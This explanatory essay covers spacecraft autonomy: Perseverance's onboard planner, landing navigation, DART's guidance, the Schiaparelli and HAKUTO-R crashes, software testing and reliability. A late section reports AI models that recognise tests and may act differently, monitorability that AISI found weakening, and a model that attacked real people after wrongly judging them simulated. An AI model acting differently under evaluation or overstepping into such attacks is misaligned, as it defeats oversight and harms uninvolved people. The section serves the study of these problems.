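Because the planner cannot backtrack, it can miss a schedule that would have worked. Suppose activity A has the higher priority, takes an hour and may run at any time between noon and 2 p.m. Activity B also takes an hour but must start at noon, and the two cannot overlap. If the planner places A at noon, it has no room for B. A planner that could backtrack, as Remote Agent's could, would move A to 1 p.m. and fit in both. Operators can get the same result by giving B the higher priority, but they have to notice the conflict first.

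JPL accepted this weakness to save computing time. Perseverance's main processor runs at 133 million cycles a second, while a phone's runs at a few billion. About 90 programs share it, some of them essential to the rover's safety. Parjan and Gaines, in *In OBP We Trust*, explain that operators can list up to 100 activities, but the planner considers only some of them at a time because scheduling takes longer as the number grows. In the first year, the planner took six seconds on average to produce a schedule, far less than Remote Agent needed on its older computer.

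A second program, the plan controller, carries out the schedule and checks it about once a second. It can start an activity early if the rover is idle, or delay one that is not ready, without a new schedule. It calls on the planner only for larger changes. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, lists the events that trigger rescheduling:

- a new plan starts, or the rover wakes up
- an activity fails, or the controller stops it or cancels it after too long a delay
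- an activity ends earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set amount
- a timer runs out, which happens every hour while the rover is awake

The rover revises its schedule 16 times a day on average.

### When an activity ends early

This example uses invented times but follows the planner's rules. Operators allow 60 minutes to warm the wheel motors, 120 minutes for a drive and 30 minutes for pictures afterwards. The day is warmer and the ground easier than they expected, so the heating takes 40 minutes and the drive takes 100.

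| Activity | With fixed times | With the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Warm the motors | 11:00–11:40 | 11:00–11:40 |
| Drive | 12:00–13:40 | 11:40–13:20 |
| Take pictures | 14:00–14:30 | 13:20–13:50 |

A fixed timetable leaves the rover idle for 20 minutes before the drive and another 20 after it. When the planner is used, the controller starts the drive as soon as the motors are warm. The drive then ends 20 minutes sooner than predicted, which triggers a new schedule. The rover finishes its pictures 40 minutes ahead of the fixed timetable. The planner adds a film of dust devils if operators have listed it as optional and the battery will stay above the permitted minimum. Otherwise the rover can sleep until the next radio pass.

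If the drive failed, what the rover did next would depend on the conditions operators had set. The rover would still take the pictures if they required only that the drive had ended, but the planner would drop a study of a rock at the destination if it required that the drive had succeeded.

The planner can also save energy when an activity fails. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes two attempts to drill rock samples that failed soon after the planner came into use. Each time, the planner shut the rover down instead of leaving it awake for the rest of the allotted time. This saved nearly 40% of the battery's charge, so the team could try again on the next sol without first using a sol to recharge.

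The planner controls only the timetable, and even there it cannot move a radio pass. It starts each activity by calling a sequence of commands that people have written. Its requests for the rover to sleep or wake go through the same checks as commands from Earth. Separate fault monitors track the battery, temperatures and power use. JPL also left several of the planner's features switched off, including one that would extend an activity for as long as time and energy allowed, because their benefits did not justify the work of testing them and preparing them for use.

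### The planner's record

By December 2025 the Onboard Planner had run more than 400 plans over more than 700 sols and carried out over 12,000 activities, according to Chien's 2026 conference talk, *Trusted AI on Mars*. In that time the rover drove over 20 kilometres and collected more than ten rock cores.

Gaines counts five incident reports in the first year that involved flaws in the planner's own software. In two of these cases the rover lost an activity. Operators kept using the planner in the next planning cycle each time. Remote Agent did not run long enough to build a record like this. JPL expanded the planner's control gradually. After a long test campaign, operators gave it control of the real rover for about 30 minutes, with dummy activities, and later for a whole sol. In regular use, it could at first only stretch or compress a timetable whose order people had fixed. JPL later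 allowed it to reorder activities and add optional ones.

Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports on a paper that found the planner raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. Any such figure depends on an estimate of what Perseverance would have done without the planner, because no second rover covered the same ground on fixed timetables. Other results make a gain of roughly that size plausible. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the activities that operators had directly required. He sees more value in the rover finishing its main work with energy to spare, so that it needs fewer sols for recharging. The planner also added nearly 800 metres of driving in the first year.

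Some of the saved energy is wasted. The battery charges while the rover sleeps, and once it is almost full, the planner keeps the computer on to prevent further charging. Operators find it hard to plan for the surplus because their forecasts of the battery's charge are still too cautious. Optional activities get around this problem. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that operators leave these activities out of the forecast and let the rover check whether it has enough energy for them.

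### Fixed sequences during conjunction

Controllers took the planner out of use from 8 November to 1 December 2023, during a solar conjunction, and returned the rover to fixed sequences. Parjan and Gaines report that the planner had been useful just beforehand, when the drive to the rover's parking place for the conjunction went 70 metres farther than predicted and freed a sol for other work. They do not explain why controllers switched back to fixed sequences.

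A lack of trust is one possible reason. The planner had been in regular use for only five weeks, and operators could not have counted on correcting a fault while the Sun interfered with the radio link. But the planner is also less useful when the rover is parked, because most of its gains come from drives and other activities of uncertain length. Without them, a fixed sequence loses little time and lets operators know in advance what the rover will do each day.

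In 2023, controllers gave the rover the least freedom over its schedule during the weeks of conjunction, when they were least able to reach it. By March 2025, Waldram could name only one other return to fixed sequences, for a software update. The next conjunction came in January 2026, just after the period Chien's tally covers, and it is unclear whether controllers switched the planner off again after two years of experience with it.

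## Landings and impacts that finish before a command could arrive

Perseverance could not pause its descent through the Martian atmosphere to wait for its drivers, as it could after landing, and nobody could reattach a parachute or heat shield that it had released too soon.

*Mars 2020 Perseverance Trajectory Reconstruction and Performance from Launch through Landing* (Wong, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) puts the rover's atmospheric entry at 20:36:50 UTC on 18 February 2021, touchdown at 20:43:49 and confirmation on Earth at 20:55:11. The descent took 6 minutes 59 seconds, and the signal took 11 minutes 22 seconds to reach Earth. When engineers learned that the craft had entered the atmosphere, the rover had already been on the ground for more than four minutes.

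The times and heights below follow from the flight data in Karlgaard, Schoenenberger and colleagues' *Mars Entry, Descent, and Landing Instrumentation 2 Trajectory, Aerodynamics, and Atmosphere Reconstruction*. Both time columns are in minutes and seconds after entry.

| Event | On Mars | Height above landing site | Earliest news on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 0:00 | 131 km | 11:22 |
| Steering begins | 0:51 | 61 km | 12:13 |
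| Parachute opens | 4:01 | 12.6 km | 15:23 |
| Heat shield drops | 4:23 | 10.5 km | 15:45 |
| Craft leaves parachute | 5:58 | 2.2 km | 17:20 |
| Touchdown | 6:59 | 0 | 18:21 |

A command had to leave Earth at least 4 minutes 23 seconds before entry to reach the craft before touchdown, so nobody could have based it on anything that happened during the descent.

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) uses Mars landings as an example of when onboard control is essential, because the whole descent takes less time than a one-way signal. But signal time depends on the date, and when Mars is nearest, a round trip takes 6.1 minutes, slightly less than Perseverance's descent. Even then, a person would have less than a minute to notice a problem and respond, and only if it arose right at the start.

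The craft adjusted its own flight throughout. Small thrusters turned the capsule to redirect its lift and correct for differences in air density. The upper atmosphere was up to 150% denser than engineers had predicted, so steering began earlier. According to JPL, the craft timed its parachute by its distance from the target. After it left the parachute, eight engines slowed it almost to a hover, and a descent stage lowered the rover on nylon cords.

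### Matching the ground to a map

Jezero Crater has cliffs, dunes and boulders that could have destroyed the Perseverance rover. To avoid them, the craft used terrain-relative navigation, which works out a vehicle's position by comparing pictures of the ground with a stored map. The heat shield had covered the camera, so the craft had to do this in the 94 seconds between dropping the shield and leaving the parachute.

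Johnson (2021), in *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System*, allows for a starting error of 3.2 km in the craft's estimate of its position. The system reduced the error in stages:

1. It used its estimated height and tilt to rescale each picture to match the map.
2. It took patches from three pictures and searched for each one across a wide area of a coarse map.
3. It compared the matches, threw out those that disagreed with the rest, and calculated a rough position.
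4. It then matched up to 150 smaller patches per picture against a finer map, and combined the results with measurements of the craft's motion.

If a patch matches the map 900 metres east of where the craft expected it, the craft is probably about 900 metres east of its estimated position. One match could be a coincidence, but many matches with the same offset are unlikely to be. The image sizes in JPL's *Terrain Relative Navigation* imply that the coarse search covered a square about 12 km wide for each patch, and the fine search a square about 600 metres wide. The system was designed to get its position error below 40 metres within ten seconds.

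A second program then chose the safest landing place that the craft had enough fuel to reach. Before launch, people had used images from orbit to mark the hazards and safe places in Jezero. The program could move the touchdown point by up to 600 metres. Zheng, Shamah and colleagues (2022) report in *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* that the rover landed 5 metres from the chosen point, against a requirement of 60 metres.

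The craft chose its landing place by itself, but people had already judged which places were safe. The program could not have detected a dangerous rock that was missing from the map. The system was built only for certain conditions, including ground slopes below 15 degrees and a Sun between 25 and 55 degrees above the horizon. If it failed, the older landing system could still land the craft, though with a greater risk of hitting something.

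### DART's last four hours

NASA built the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, or DART, to test whether a spacecraft could change an asteroid's path by crashing into it. The target was Dimorphos, a moon roughly 160 metres wide that orbits the asteroid Didymos. In slides for GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, the mission team wrote that it knew little about the target and would not find out in time.

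DART's camera could detect the asteroids Didymos and Dimorphos about 30 days ahead, but they looked like a single object until the final hours. At 19:09 UTC on 26 September 2022, a program called SMART Nav took over the steering. DART was then about 88,000 km from its target and approaching at 6 km per second. It hit Dimorphos at 23:14:24.

SMART Nav processed a picture every second. It kept the pixels above a set brightness, grouped neighbouring ones into blobs and found the centre of each. Didymos was the bigger, brighter blob. Astronomers had predicted where its moon would be relative to it, so SMART Nav searched that region for a second blob and ignored specks elsewhere, such as those caused by radiation hitting the camera.

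Once SMART Nav had locked on to Dimorphos, it steered DART by proportional navigation, a method that Chen, Jensenius and colleagues list among the keywords of their paper *SMART Nav*. A spacecraft is on a collision course if the direction to its target stays constant while the distance shrinks. When the direction drifted, SMART Nav estimated how far DART would miss by. It then decided whether to fire the thrusters based on the uncertainty of that estimate, the remaining fuel and the time left.

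Johns Hopkins APL, which built DART, gives the round-trip signal delay as 1.5 minutes, during which the spacecraft travelled about 540 km. "We can't joystick the ride from the ground," said Michelle Chen, who led the SMART Nav team. A command sent less than 45 seconds before impact would have arrived too late. If a person needed a minute to decide, the last picture they could act on in time was taken two and a half minutes before impact, when DART was still 900 km away.

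The delay therefore ruled out live supervision only for the last few minutes. For most of the four hours, controllers could in principle have sent corrections. The team had a good reason to hand over control earlier, since Dimorphos came into view late and an onboard program could respond to each new picture at once. The earlier handover also let SMART Nav settle on its target well before it was too late for human help to arrive.

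### Schiaparelli's altitude below ground

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent the Schiaparelli lander to Mars in 2016 to practise landing for a later mission, but it crashed on 19 October. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) sets out the findings of the official inquiry, which reconstructed the descent from data the lander had sent to its mothership.

When Schiaparelli's parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and the sensor set a flag to show that it had saturated. While the flag was set, the software calculated the lander's tilt as if it were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, although it was really swinging back and forth. Engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. At 150 degrees per second, for example, 15 milliseconds would add about 2 degrees to the estimated tilt, whereas just over a second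 would add 165 degrees. Schiaparelli's estimate ended up wrong by 165 degrees, so its computer calculated that the lander was hanging almost upside down.

The swinging soon died away, and the lander descended normally. Then its radar began to measure the distance to the ground along the lander's axis. The software converted this distance, *r*, to an altitude using the estimated tilt from vertical, *θ*:

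**altitude = *r* × cos *θ***

The real tilt was under 3 degrees, so the altitude was almost exactly *r*. But the cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, which turned a distance of 4 km into an altitude of −3.9 km.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | Parachute fires; the sensor saturates shortly afterwards |
| 14:46:19 | Radar switches on and measures correctly |
| 14:46:46 | Software accepts the radar despite a failed consistency check |
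| 14:46:49 | Lander releases its parachute and back shell |
| 14:46:51 | Thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | Thrusters stop, about 3.7 km up |
| 14:47:28 | Lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |

The consistency check compared the radar readings with the lander's own estimates of its motion and altitude, and correctly detected a mismatch for more than five seconds. But the designers had assumed that any mismatch would come from a radar fault. Because the lander could not land without radar, they had programmed the software to use the readings anyway after a time limit. The software then combined a correct distance with a wrong tilt and calculated an altitude low enough to release the parachute.

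The thrusters stopped for a similar reason. The software switched them off when the lander's energy, calculated from its height and speed, fell below a threshold. A large negative height made the calculated energy negative, so the thrusters fired for only the minimum 3 seconds. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned time as 30 seconds. The lander then switched to its surface mode while it was still falling.

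The software did what its specification required, apart from a sign error that made no difference to the outcome. The inquiry blamed the people and process behind it. When the sensor was delivered, nobody measured how long the flag lasted, and the parachute simulations left out the changes in canopy shape that can cause such swinging. Money was also short, and the project had gone from duplicate electronics to a single set. Pressure to meet the launch date encouraged shortcuts in fault handling.

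### A lander that rejected a correct reading

Schiaparelli used a wrong altitude because it lacked a good check, whereas a check that the Japanese company ispace had added to its Moon lander led to the lander's loss in April 2023.

As the HAKUTO-R Mission 1 lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater on the way to its landing site inside, the ground dropped by about 3 km and the altitude measured by its laser rose by the same amount. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) explains that the software treated this jump as a sensor fault and ignored the laser from then on. SpaceNews reported that Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer, told reporters this filtering was meant to protect the lander if a sensor failed.

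Without the laser, the software's altitude estimate reached zero while the lander was still about 5 km up. The lander had slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown. It kept sinking at about that speed until it ran out of fuel, then fell and hit the surface at over 100 metres per second.

ispace had originally chosen a plain with few craters. It moved the site after a major design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route.

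Distance did not make supervision impossible here, because a signal takes 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and the lander stayed in contact until it crashed. But controllers would still have had to notice that the laser's readings were correct and have a way to make the software use them again while enough fuel remained.

### Simple checks or broader reasoning

Comparing Schiaparelli's estimated altitude with its radar data would have exposed the error, because a lander cannot be below the ground while its radar is receiving echoes from the ground beneath it. Tolker-Nielsen's report recommends checking that altitude is never negative. But the software had already detected a conflict, and this did not save the lander because it had no other way to continue and no fallback state in which to wait.

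A plausibility check would therefore have been enough only if the lander also had a backup landing procedure. The inquiry board believed that one was possible with the equipment on board, since the radar could have helped work out the lander's tilt. Even the crude assumption that the lander was hanging straight down would have given its altitude to within about 0.2%, which would have kept the parachute attached for longer.

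HAKUTO-R shows how a plausibility check can cause a crash. The Schiaparelli report also recommends checking for sudden changes in altitude, which is close to what ispace's filter did. A negative height above the ground is impossible anywhere, but a sudden change may only mean that the lander has passed over a cliff. ispace could have made its filter safer by giving it a terrain map, or by letting it accept the laser's readings again if they stayed consistent.

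Another simple rule could have caught the error later, because a lander at zero altitude cannot keep descending. The lander would have had to act quickly, because falling 5 km on the Moon builds up a speed of about 127 metres per second, and cancelling that speed takes at least as much fuel as hovering for nearly 80 seconds.

The argument for broader reasoning is that designers may not know which rules they need until after an inquiry. Schiaparelli's designers had not considered saturation a danger, and ispace's had prepared for a broken sensor when the real problem was a cliff. A program that could use all the evidence together might have found the right explanation without a rule for that case. Remote Agent's diagnosis program, Livingstone, did something like this, but only for the kinds of fault its models included. A general-purpose model would already contain information about craters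 and parachutes, so nobody would have to list them.

It would also need the authority to overrule an instrument, which ispace's filter had and applied wrongly. A wrong diagnosis would be as final as a bad rule, and there would be little time to reconsider it. Schiaparelli, for example, released its parachute 30 seconds after its radar came on.

For these two crashes, the case for simple rules with a backup procedure is stronger, because the rules would have needed only a few readings that the landers already had, and engineers could have tested them in advance. Engineers could also have foreseen both faults. ESA's contractors could have measured how long the sensor's flag lasted, and ispace could have simulated a flight over the rim of Atlas Crater. They would have had years to interpret the results, rather than the seconds available during a landing. Two failures are too few to show how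 often a lander will meet a fault that no simple rule would catch.

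## Testing flight software in place of watching it

Schiaparelli's landing software met its specification and still crashed the lander, so checking the code against the specification would not have prevented the crash. Engineers therefore check both that software meets its specification (verification) and that it serves its purpose in use (validation). When nobody can supervise a machine live, engineers have to use these checks to find the mistakes a supervisor would otherwise catch.

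JPL documented its checks on Perseverance's Onboard Planner unusually well. It did most of the testing in spring 2022, more than a year after the rover landed. The rover was still following fixed schedules at the time, so engineers could draw on hundreds of sols of real operations before they switched to the planner.

### From requirements to test cases

The test team began with 154 requirements, short statements of what the software must do. It covered them with 32 "verification activities", each a set of related test cases, and kept a table of which tests gave evidence for which requirement, according to Parjan and Gaines. A test engineer discussed the proposed cases with the programmers, tried them in a quick simulator, ran them formally and searched the results for anything unexpected. The tests counted only after reviewers approved a report on them.

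One set of tests covered activities that depend on others. In one, activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. An engineer sent a command that made A fail, and the planner correctly dropped C. It still ran D and E, because their conditions allowed for an earlier activity to be dropped. The rover's drivers planned to arrange their activities this way so that one failure would not cancel everything after it.

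Another case tested a requirement that looks wrong at first. If activity B may run only when X has not been scheduled, but no activity called X exists in the current plan or the two before it, the software must treat the condition as unmet, even though X has not been scheduled. A mistyped reference therefore blocks an activity instead of letting it through. A test can confirm that the software follows this rule, but only people who know how operators write plans can judge whether the rule is sensible.

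Validation also changed the planner. JPL had postponed the feature that lets operators list more activities than the planner considers at once. Tests of the whole system showed that plans covering several sols needed more activities than expected, so JPL moved the feature into the first release.

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) gives a later tally of 35 verification activities, 182 test cases, and 139 requirements and guidance items passed. Reich and Chien may have grouped the requirements differently.

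### Four substitutes for Mars

The team used four test systems, each more realistic and slower to work with than the one before.

| Test system | Planner | Other flight software | Flight computer | Battery, motors and instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plansim | Real | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Workstation Testset | Real | Real | Simulated | Simulated |
| Mission System Testbed | Real | Real | Real | Simulated |
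| Vehicle System Testbed | Real | Real | Real | Real, on a twin rover on Earth |

Most of the formal tests ran on the Workstation Testset, which simulates a sol in three to four hours. The team used the real computers only for questions that depended on the hardware, such as how fast the planner runs on the rover's processor.

Tests could not cover every possible day. The planner has revised its schedule up to 55 times in a single sol, and each revision can change what happens during the rest of the day. Engineers had tested the planner on the satellite Earth Observing 1 mainly with whole scenarios, using expected, extreme and randomly varied conditions. Reich and Chien considered this insufficient for Perseverance, because the surface of Mars is more variable than an orbit and a rover's activities are harder to predict. The team therefore tested mostly one capability at a time, such as heating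 or waking up, and used whole scenarios as a second check.

The test scenarios were plans that Perseverance had already carried out between sols 100 and 600, run again with the planner in control. These replays replaced a formal campaign of Monte Carlo tests, in which a computer runs a simulation many times with randomly varied conditions. Reich and Chien write that Monte Carlo tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing. Real plans contain combinations of delays and temperatures that a simulator's programmers might never think of, but only under conditions the rover has already met, and a mission to a new place has no plans to replay.

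### What the tests found

Testing exposed 57 anomalies, and the team resolved them all. Some required a software change, after which an engineer repeated the failed test. For others, the team found a workaround, such as a new flight rule restricting what operators may ask the rover to do. When JPL issued a new version of the flight software, the team reran a large share of the tests and looked for differences.

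A flight rule leaves the flaw in the program, and people have to avoid triggering it. That is reasonable for Perseverance, because people still write its plans. A machine that ran for months without new plans would need the rule in its own software, and that code would have to be tested too.

After the simulations, JPL let the planner control real machines in stages. It directed its first drive in November 2022, on the twin rover. The first of three trials on Mars, in 2023, included switching the planner off. Operators then rehearsed with the twin rover in August, and Waldram lists only one objective they did not fully meet, managing heating during the switch from one plan to the next. More than 150 staff attended training sessions. For about six months after the planner entered regular use, a specialist in its behaviour worked alongside the operators.

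Heating had caused several of the critical anomalies in testing. It depends on the time of day, whether the rover is asleep and how far warmth has spread through a part. It still caused problems on Mars, where Waldram links more than half of six reports of failed activities to it. The tests had correctly identified heating as the planner's weak point, but they had not found every problem with it.

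### A planner designed for testing

The planner is much easier to test because it never backtracks. Suppose operators list 20 activities, each with five possible start times. This planner tries at most 100 placements, while one that can reconsider every choice might have to try 5<sup>20</sup> combinations, about 95 trillion.

Testers could also work out the right schedule by hand. In one test, they gave the planner 20 activities and let it consider ten at a time. One of the ten most important was impossible because its permitted time had passed, so the eleventh should have taken its place, and it did. A planner that compared every combination of activities might produce a better schedule, but a tester would find it much harder to tell whether that schedule was correct.

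Reich and Chien describe a formula that engineers derived for the planner's running time. The engineers also proved that the planner always finishes by showing that each part of it processes a limited amount of input. One calculation, of how long to heat a part, repeated until it converged, so they replaced it with a lookup table, which takes the same time whatever the input. They also developed a way for the planner to predict its own running time and adjust how far ahead it commits to activities. This would have improved its schedules, but JPL left it out because the improvement did not justify the extra code and testing.

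### Static analysis and model checking

Static analysis examines a program's source code without running it and looks for known kinds of mistake, such as using memory that the program has already released. JPL ran a commercial analyser on the planner's roughly 56,000 lines of code. During tests of individual parts, other tools looked for memory errors and recorded which lines the tests had reached. Such tools take little effort to apply to a large program, but they cannot check whether it does what it is meant to do. Chien (2022) notes in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* that most anomalies in the autonomy software on Earth Observing 1 were systems engineering problems, not the basic coding errors these tools look for.

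Model checking can test a program's behaviour against a stated rule. Suppose a spacecraft must never warm two parts at once. Each part's heater can be off, warming, ready or failed, so two heaters have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. The model checker starts with both heaters off, follows every event that could happen next and compares each combination it reaches with the rule. If it reaches the forbidden combination, it prints the steps that led there. If it never reaches that combination, the rule holds in the model for every possible order of events.

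The number of combinations grows very quickly as engineers add heaters:

| Heaters | Combinations | Time to check them at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | Less than a millisecond |
| 10 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 30 | 1.2 billion billion | 36,500 years |

Adding a battery reading in whole percentages would multiply every figure in the table by 101. Model checkers can often skip equivalent combinations, so they have fewer to check than the table suggests. Engineers still usually have to simplify a real program before checking it, and the result applies only to the simplified version.

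### The dispute over formal methods

Model checking and static analysis are formal methods, which use analysis or exhaustive search to prove that software has a property or to find violations of it. Chien asks in his subtitle whether they are a "boon or bane" for spacecraft.

He favours formal methods partly because testing can reveal bugs but cannot prove that none remain. Even the heavily checked software of the space shuttle had 0.1 defects per thousand lines after testing, and a broad survey of other software found 1.4. At those rates, the Onboard Planner would contain between 6 and 78 undiscovered defects. The number of test cases needed also grows rapidly as a system becomes more complex. Formal methods have also worked in practice. Model checking found an error like the one that later deadlocked Remote Agent, and experts used it on critical parts of the Curiosity rover's software.

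But Chien notes that engineers need formal descriptions of the program, of how its language or algorithm behaves, and of the property they want to check. These descriptions take great effort and can be wrong. Spacecraft also combine geometry, continuous quantities such as battery charge, and clocks of different precision, all of which formal tools handle poorly. Many searches are too large to finish. Chien adds that the Curiosity analysis took world-class experts, whom most projects do not have.

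In the missions he surveyed, most of the effort went into testing and human review, and static analysis was usually the only formal method used. He nevertheless concludes that future missions will need formal methods, because tests and reviews will not be enough for more complex software.

NASA's Langley Research Center has had more success with formal methods. In *Formal Methods for Space at NASA Langley*, Goodloe, Munoz and Perez report two decades of work verifying algorithms for safe air traffic, including some that keep aircraft apart. Engineers can state the minimum distance between two aircraft in one line, but "make good use of a day on Mars" is much harder to define. A proof that the Onboard Planner heats parts correctly would also have needed an accurate model of how the rover warms up, which was one of the things its engineers were least sure of. The two records are compatible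 because formal methods work best on small, critical pieces of software with a clear definition of failure, and a planner has only some pieces like that.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a program has the same probability *p* of failing in each of *n* independent trials. The probability that it never fails is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If it has not failed, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%:

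**(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n***

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

By 29 January 2025, the Onboard Planner had run 257 plans, and no anomaly had made operators stop using it. If each plan counts as an independent trial, the upper bound on the rate of such failures is 3/257, or about 1.2% per plan. The true rate may be far lower, but 257 plans are too few to show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require 3 million plans without such a failure, which would take over 15,000 years at the same pace. Even the 1.2% bound is optimistic, because the plans were similar and JPL changed how it used the planner along the way.

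Simulation is faster. At about three hours per sol, 100 workstations could simulate 3 million sols in a little over ten years. But the bound would then apply only to the simulator, and any mistake in its model of Mars would affect every run.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider systems such as aircraft controls, which may have to fail less than once in a billion ten-hour missions. If a program just met that standard, testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

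Some engineers hoped to get around this by extrapolating from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a real program and calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years. Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two will almost never be wrong together. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

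In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) replies that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli also allow for exceptions. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same standard in 1.3 years. Littlewood reaches a similar view in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calling the levels that engineers can scientifically justify "relatively modest".

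A modest level is enough for Perseverance, since a failed activity usually means losing some science and a monitor can stop most of what would endanger the rover. Software that could kill people would need a higher level.

### Runtime assurance

Since testing always misses some faults, engineers also limit the damage a fault can do. In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted monitor takes over from a complex controller when the system is about to cross a safety limit. Auto-GCAS, which pulls a fighter jet up when it is about to hit the ground, works this way. Engineers have to check the monitor and its backup action thoroughly, but they can accept a controller they understand less well.

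The monitor has to act before the limit, because the backup action uses time, distance or energy. Perseverance's operators plan drives to keep the battery at 40% or above, and the rover can cut a drive short if the charge gets too low. If stopping and parking used 2% of the charge, a monitor would have to intervene at 42%. Intervening earlier would be safer but would interrupt more drives that were going well.

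Earth Observing 1's engineers studied more than 80 ways that wrong operations could harm the satellite. They then enforced its flight rules separately in the ground procedures, the planner, the program that carried out the plans, the basic flight software and the hardware. They generated some of the checks automatically from the planner's description of activities and resources. This saved work, but an error in the description could also pass into the checks.

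A monitor needs a limit that it can measure and a safe alternative to switch to, which Schiaparelli lacked.

### Certifying software that learns from data

Engineers can test software against requirements only if somebody can write down what the software must do. A neural network's behaviour comes from the data used to train it, so engineers cannot trace a requirement to particular lines of code. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains that the aviation industry still wants such software for tasks that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as interpreting the view outside an aircraft in poor visibility.

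EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, has worked on this problem with the American organisation SAE International since 2019. It opened a draft standard for machine learning, ED-324, for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE now lists 31 December 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the European Union's aviation regulator is also moving towards requirements for specific domains.

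A narrow domain makes the problem manageable. For a network that recognises runways, engineers can define an operating envelope of weather, light, distance and angle, and collect test pictures from across it. If the network makes no mistakes on 30,000 independent pictures, its error rate within that envelope is probably below 1 in 10,000. A simple monitor can also compare the network's answers with the aircraft's navigation data.

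A general-purpose agent has to handle whatever turns up, so no one can list the situations to sample, and testers may disagree about the right response to many of them. The 3/*n* bound still applies, but only to the mix of tasks the testers chose.

General-purpose models do have a statistical advantage, because many copies of the same model can work at once and complete millions of tasks in the time the Onboard Planner takes to run a few plans. That record is useful evidence about faults that could appear in any kind of work, such as ignoring an instruction, but weak evidence about how the model would deal with a stuck valve near Saturn.

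### Models that recognise a test

Any inference from tests assumes that a system will behave the same way in use. That is a safe assumption for the Onboard Planner, because its simple rules don't depend on whether its inputs come from Mars or a simulator. A language model, however, may detect signs of a test and behave differently.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models are becoming harder to oversee in several ways. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the properties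 that make oversight possible are weakening faster than AISI expected.

The 96% figure shows how often the model suspected a test, but a model could suspect one every time and still behave as it would in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, looks for evidence of changed behaviour. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, reviewers linked the model's internal recognition of a test to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

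After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. Suppose the model suspected a test in 96% of them. In the worst case, those runs reveal nothing about its behaviour at other times, which leaves only 120 runs and raises the bound to 2.5%. The real loss of evidence is probably smaller, but its size won't be known until someone measures the effect.

Models also make the opposite mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in July 2026 in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the cybersecurity test it was taking. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said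 an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

This mistake would be especially dangerous on a spacecraft, because engineers regularly test spacecraft with false readings, as they did with Remote Agent. A general-purpose model that had been through hundreds of these tests might treat a real fault as another one, with nobody close enough to correct it. More realistic simulators would make tests harder to recognise, but they would also make a real emergency look more like a test. Runtime assurance offers some protection, since a limit on battery charge applies whatever the model concludes about its situation, but it does not help with decisions that engineers cannot reduce to a measurable limit.

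## Outer-planet and interstellar missions as a case for general intelligence on board

NASA had been landing machines on Mars for 45 years when Perseverance arrived. Engineers learned more about the ground and the weather from each one, and they built that knowledge into the rover's rules. Designers of outer-planet missions can't learn this way because a single trip takes many years. One answer, set out in The Planetary Report, is to send "a more intelligent, more adaptive robot" that learns about an unknown world by itself.

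This is the strongest case for a general-purpose agent on a spacecraft, more because designers cannot foresee what the craft will encounter than because it is far away. Distance only requires the craft to act alone, which Voyager already does with its thruster rule. Broad reasoning would help most when the craft must respond before Earth can and nobody could have written down the right response in advance.

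### Repairs across billions of kilometres

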